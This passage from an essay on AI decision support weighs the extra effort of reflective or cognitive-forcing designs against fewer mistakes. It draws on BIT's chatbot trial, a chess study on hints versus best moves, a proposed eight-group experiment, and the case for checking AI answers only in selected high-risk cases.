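break-even cost of a mistake = cost of the extra effort / reduction in the chance of a mistake

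If a design takes nine more minutes of the user's time, worth $3, and makes a mistake three percentage points less likely, it is worth using when a mistake costs more than $100. Comparing costs this way is more useful than dividing quality by effort, which would give a high score to a design that takes almost no time and helps very little.

A plot of BIT's results shows why testing on one task isn't enough. For the unreliable route, the ordinary required chatbot practically dominates the reflective one because it took the same time and reduced the bias far more. For the subscription, having no AI dominates every chatbot.

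Each point also needs an uncertainty interval on both axes, because a design may look dominated only by chance. Researchers should plot cases where the AI is right separately from cases where it is wrong, since an average can hide a gain in one and a loss in the other. If possible, the horizontal axis should separate effort spent on the decision from effort spent on the tool. In BIT's trial, participants spent some of the extra minutes waiting for the chatbot to reply.

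### Whether new ideas come with less effort

In the investment study, the assistant that took less time also seemed to provide slightly more new insight. That doesn't show that taking less time and providing more insight are linked, because the assistants also differed in whether they could name funds and whether they required users to write.

New information should take more effort than familiar information, because people have to work out what it means for their plan. In the think-aloud study of sepsis treatment, an unexpected note about a patient's heart valve led doctors to look for more evidence. But the extra effort can be small. The note about Maya's rent clause is new to her, takes ten seconds to read and requires no writing.

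An experiment could separate these features by varying three things independently:

- **Novelty:** The AI raises either points that most people think of alone or points that few people think of. A pilot study without AI would show which are which, and experts would match the two sets for relevance and importance.
- **Writing:** People either have to write down their reasons or don't.
- **Timing:** The AI's points appear either at the start or after five minutes with the case.

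This makes eight groups. Everyone would face the same decision with the same minimum time, and the AI's points would be equally long. Participants assigned to write would do so before seeing the AI's points in the delayed groups and after seeing them in the others. Researchers would score the decisions, ask separately how hard it was to decide and how hard it was to use the tool, and code which points people used. They could add two groups without AI, one that writes and one that doesn't, to test whether writing alone improves decisions.

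A study would need about 350 people in total to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations for any one feature. It would need about 1,400 to detect an interaction of the same size, such as new points helping more when people have written first.

If rare points improve decisions without raising effort much, and writing raises effort whatever the AI contributes, a design could give people new ideas without demanding much extra effort. If rare points help only people who have written first, the writing step is worth keeping.

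### Tests after the AI is gone

Effort that doesn't improve today's decision may still improve later ones. To find out, researchers have to take the AI away and test people again on new cases.

BIT tested for learning at the end of its survey, with one question about gym memberships and one about a cinema ticket. People who had used a chatbot, reflective or not, were no less biased than people who had worked alone. This is weak evidence against learning, because the chatbot users had seen only one example of each bias and many had just been told what to choose. But it suggests that a few minutes of AI questions won't teach people to recognise a bias without help.

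A chess experiment by Poulidis and colleagues at the Wharton School, described in RealKM's *What form should AI-driven advice take?*, found a clearer difference. About 300 players got one of two kinds of help or none. Some saw the best move at certain points in the game, while others got a signal that a position was important and had to find the move themselves. Seeing the best move helped more at the time, but those players did worse once the help stopped, whereas the signals led to stronger play afterwards. Signals suit chess well because an engine can identify critical positions and players already know how to look for a good move.

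The 2024 paper on adaptive support shows that helping people learn is harder than helping them decide accurately. Its system consistently improved people's decisions, but versions trained to help people learn only partly succeeded.

All of these tests measure how people perform once the help stops, so the results may partly reflect tiredness or the disruption of losing a familiar tool. A better test would bring people back after a week or more and give them new cases of the same kind. It would include a group that had practised without AI, and it would count everyone originally assigned, since people who disliked a demanding design are less likely to return. Participants would probably also need feedback on outcomes while practising, because people can rehearse bad reasoning as easily as good.

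The value of such learning depends on how often the person will face similar decisions. A trainee doctor who spends an extra ten minutes on each of 20 cases may benefit for decades. Maya will choose a flat only a few more times in her life.

### The case for low-effort support

Quickly accepting an AI's answer is sometimes the best available choice, though research on decision support often treats it as a failure. A doctor with 40 patients can't examine every recommendation at length, and spending ten minutes checking one leaves ten fewer for other patients. In a simulation by Payne and colleagues, the thorough method that performed best with enough time became one of the worst when time was short.

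The argument gets stronger as AI improves. The simulated AIs in the experiments by Buçinca and Vasconcelos were wrong on a quarter or a fifth of the questions, so checking their answers could catch many errors. Current models make far fewer mistakes on many tasks, and the lease example shows how quickly the benefit of checking disappears. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, when the AI was better than people at a task, people working with it did worse on average than the AI alone. Asking them to think harder about every answer could widen that gap.

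The average error rate is the wrong basis for deciding whether to check an AI's answer if a few mistakes are much more harmful than the rest. Checking a drug dose may be worthwhile even if the AI is right 999 times in 1,000, provided the check is quick and reliably catches dangerous doses. People are also tempted to skip worthwhile checks for convenience, especially when a mistake would harm someone else.

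Buçinca and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise, which is to use cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the final decision. This requires knowing where the AI tends to fail, which its users usually don't. A hospital could find out by having doctors judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers, then following up the cases where the doctors and the AI disagree. The extra work would be limited to the sampled cases.
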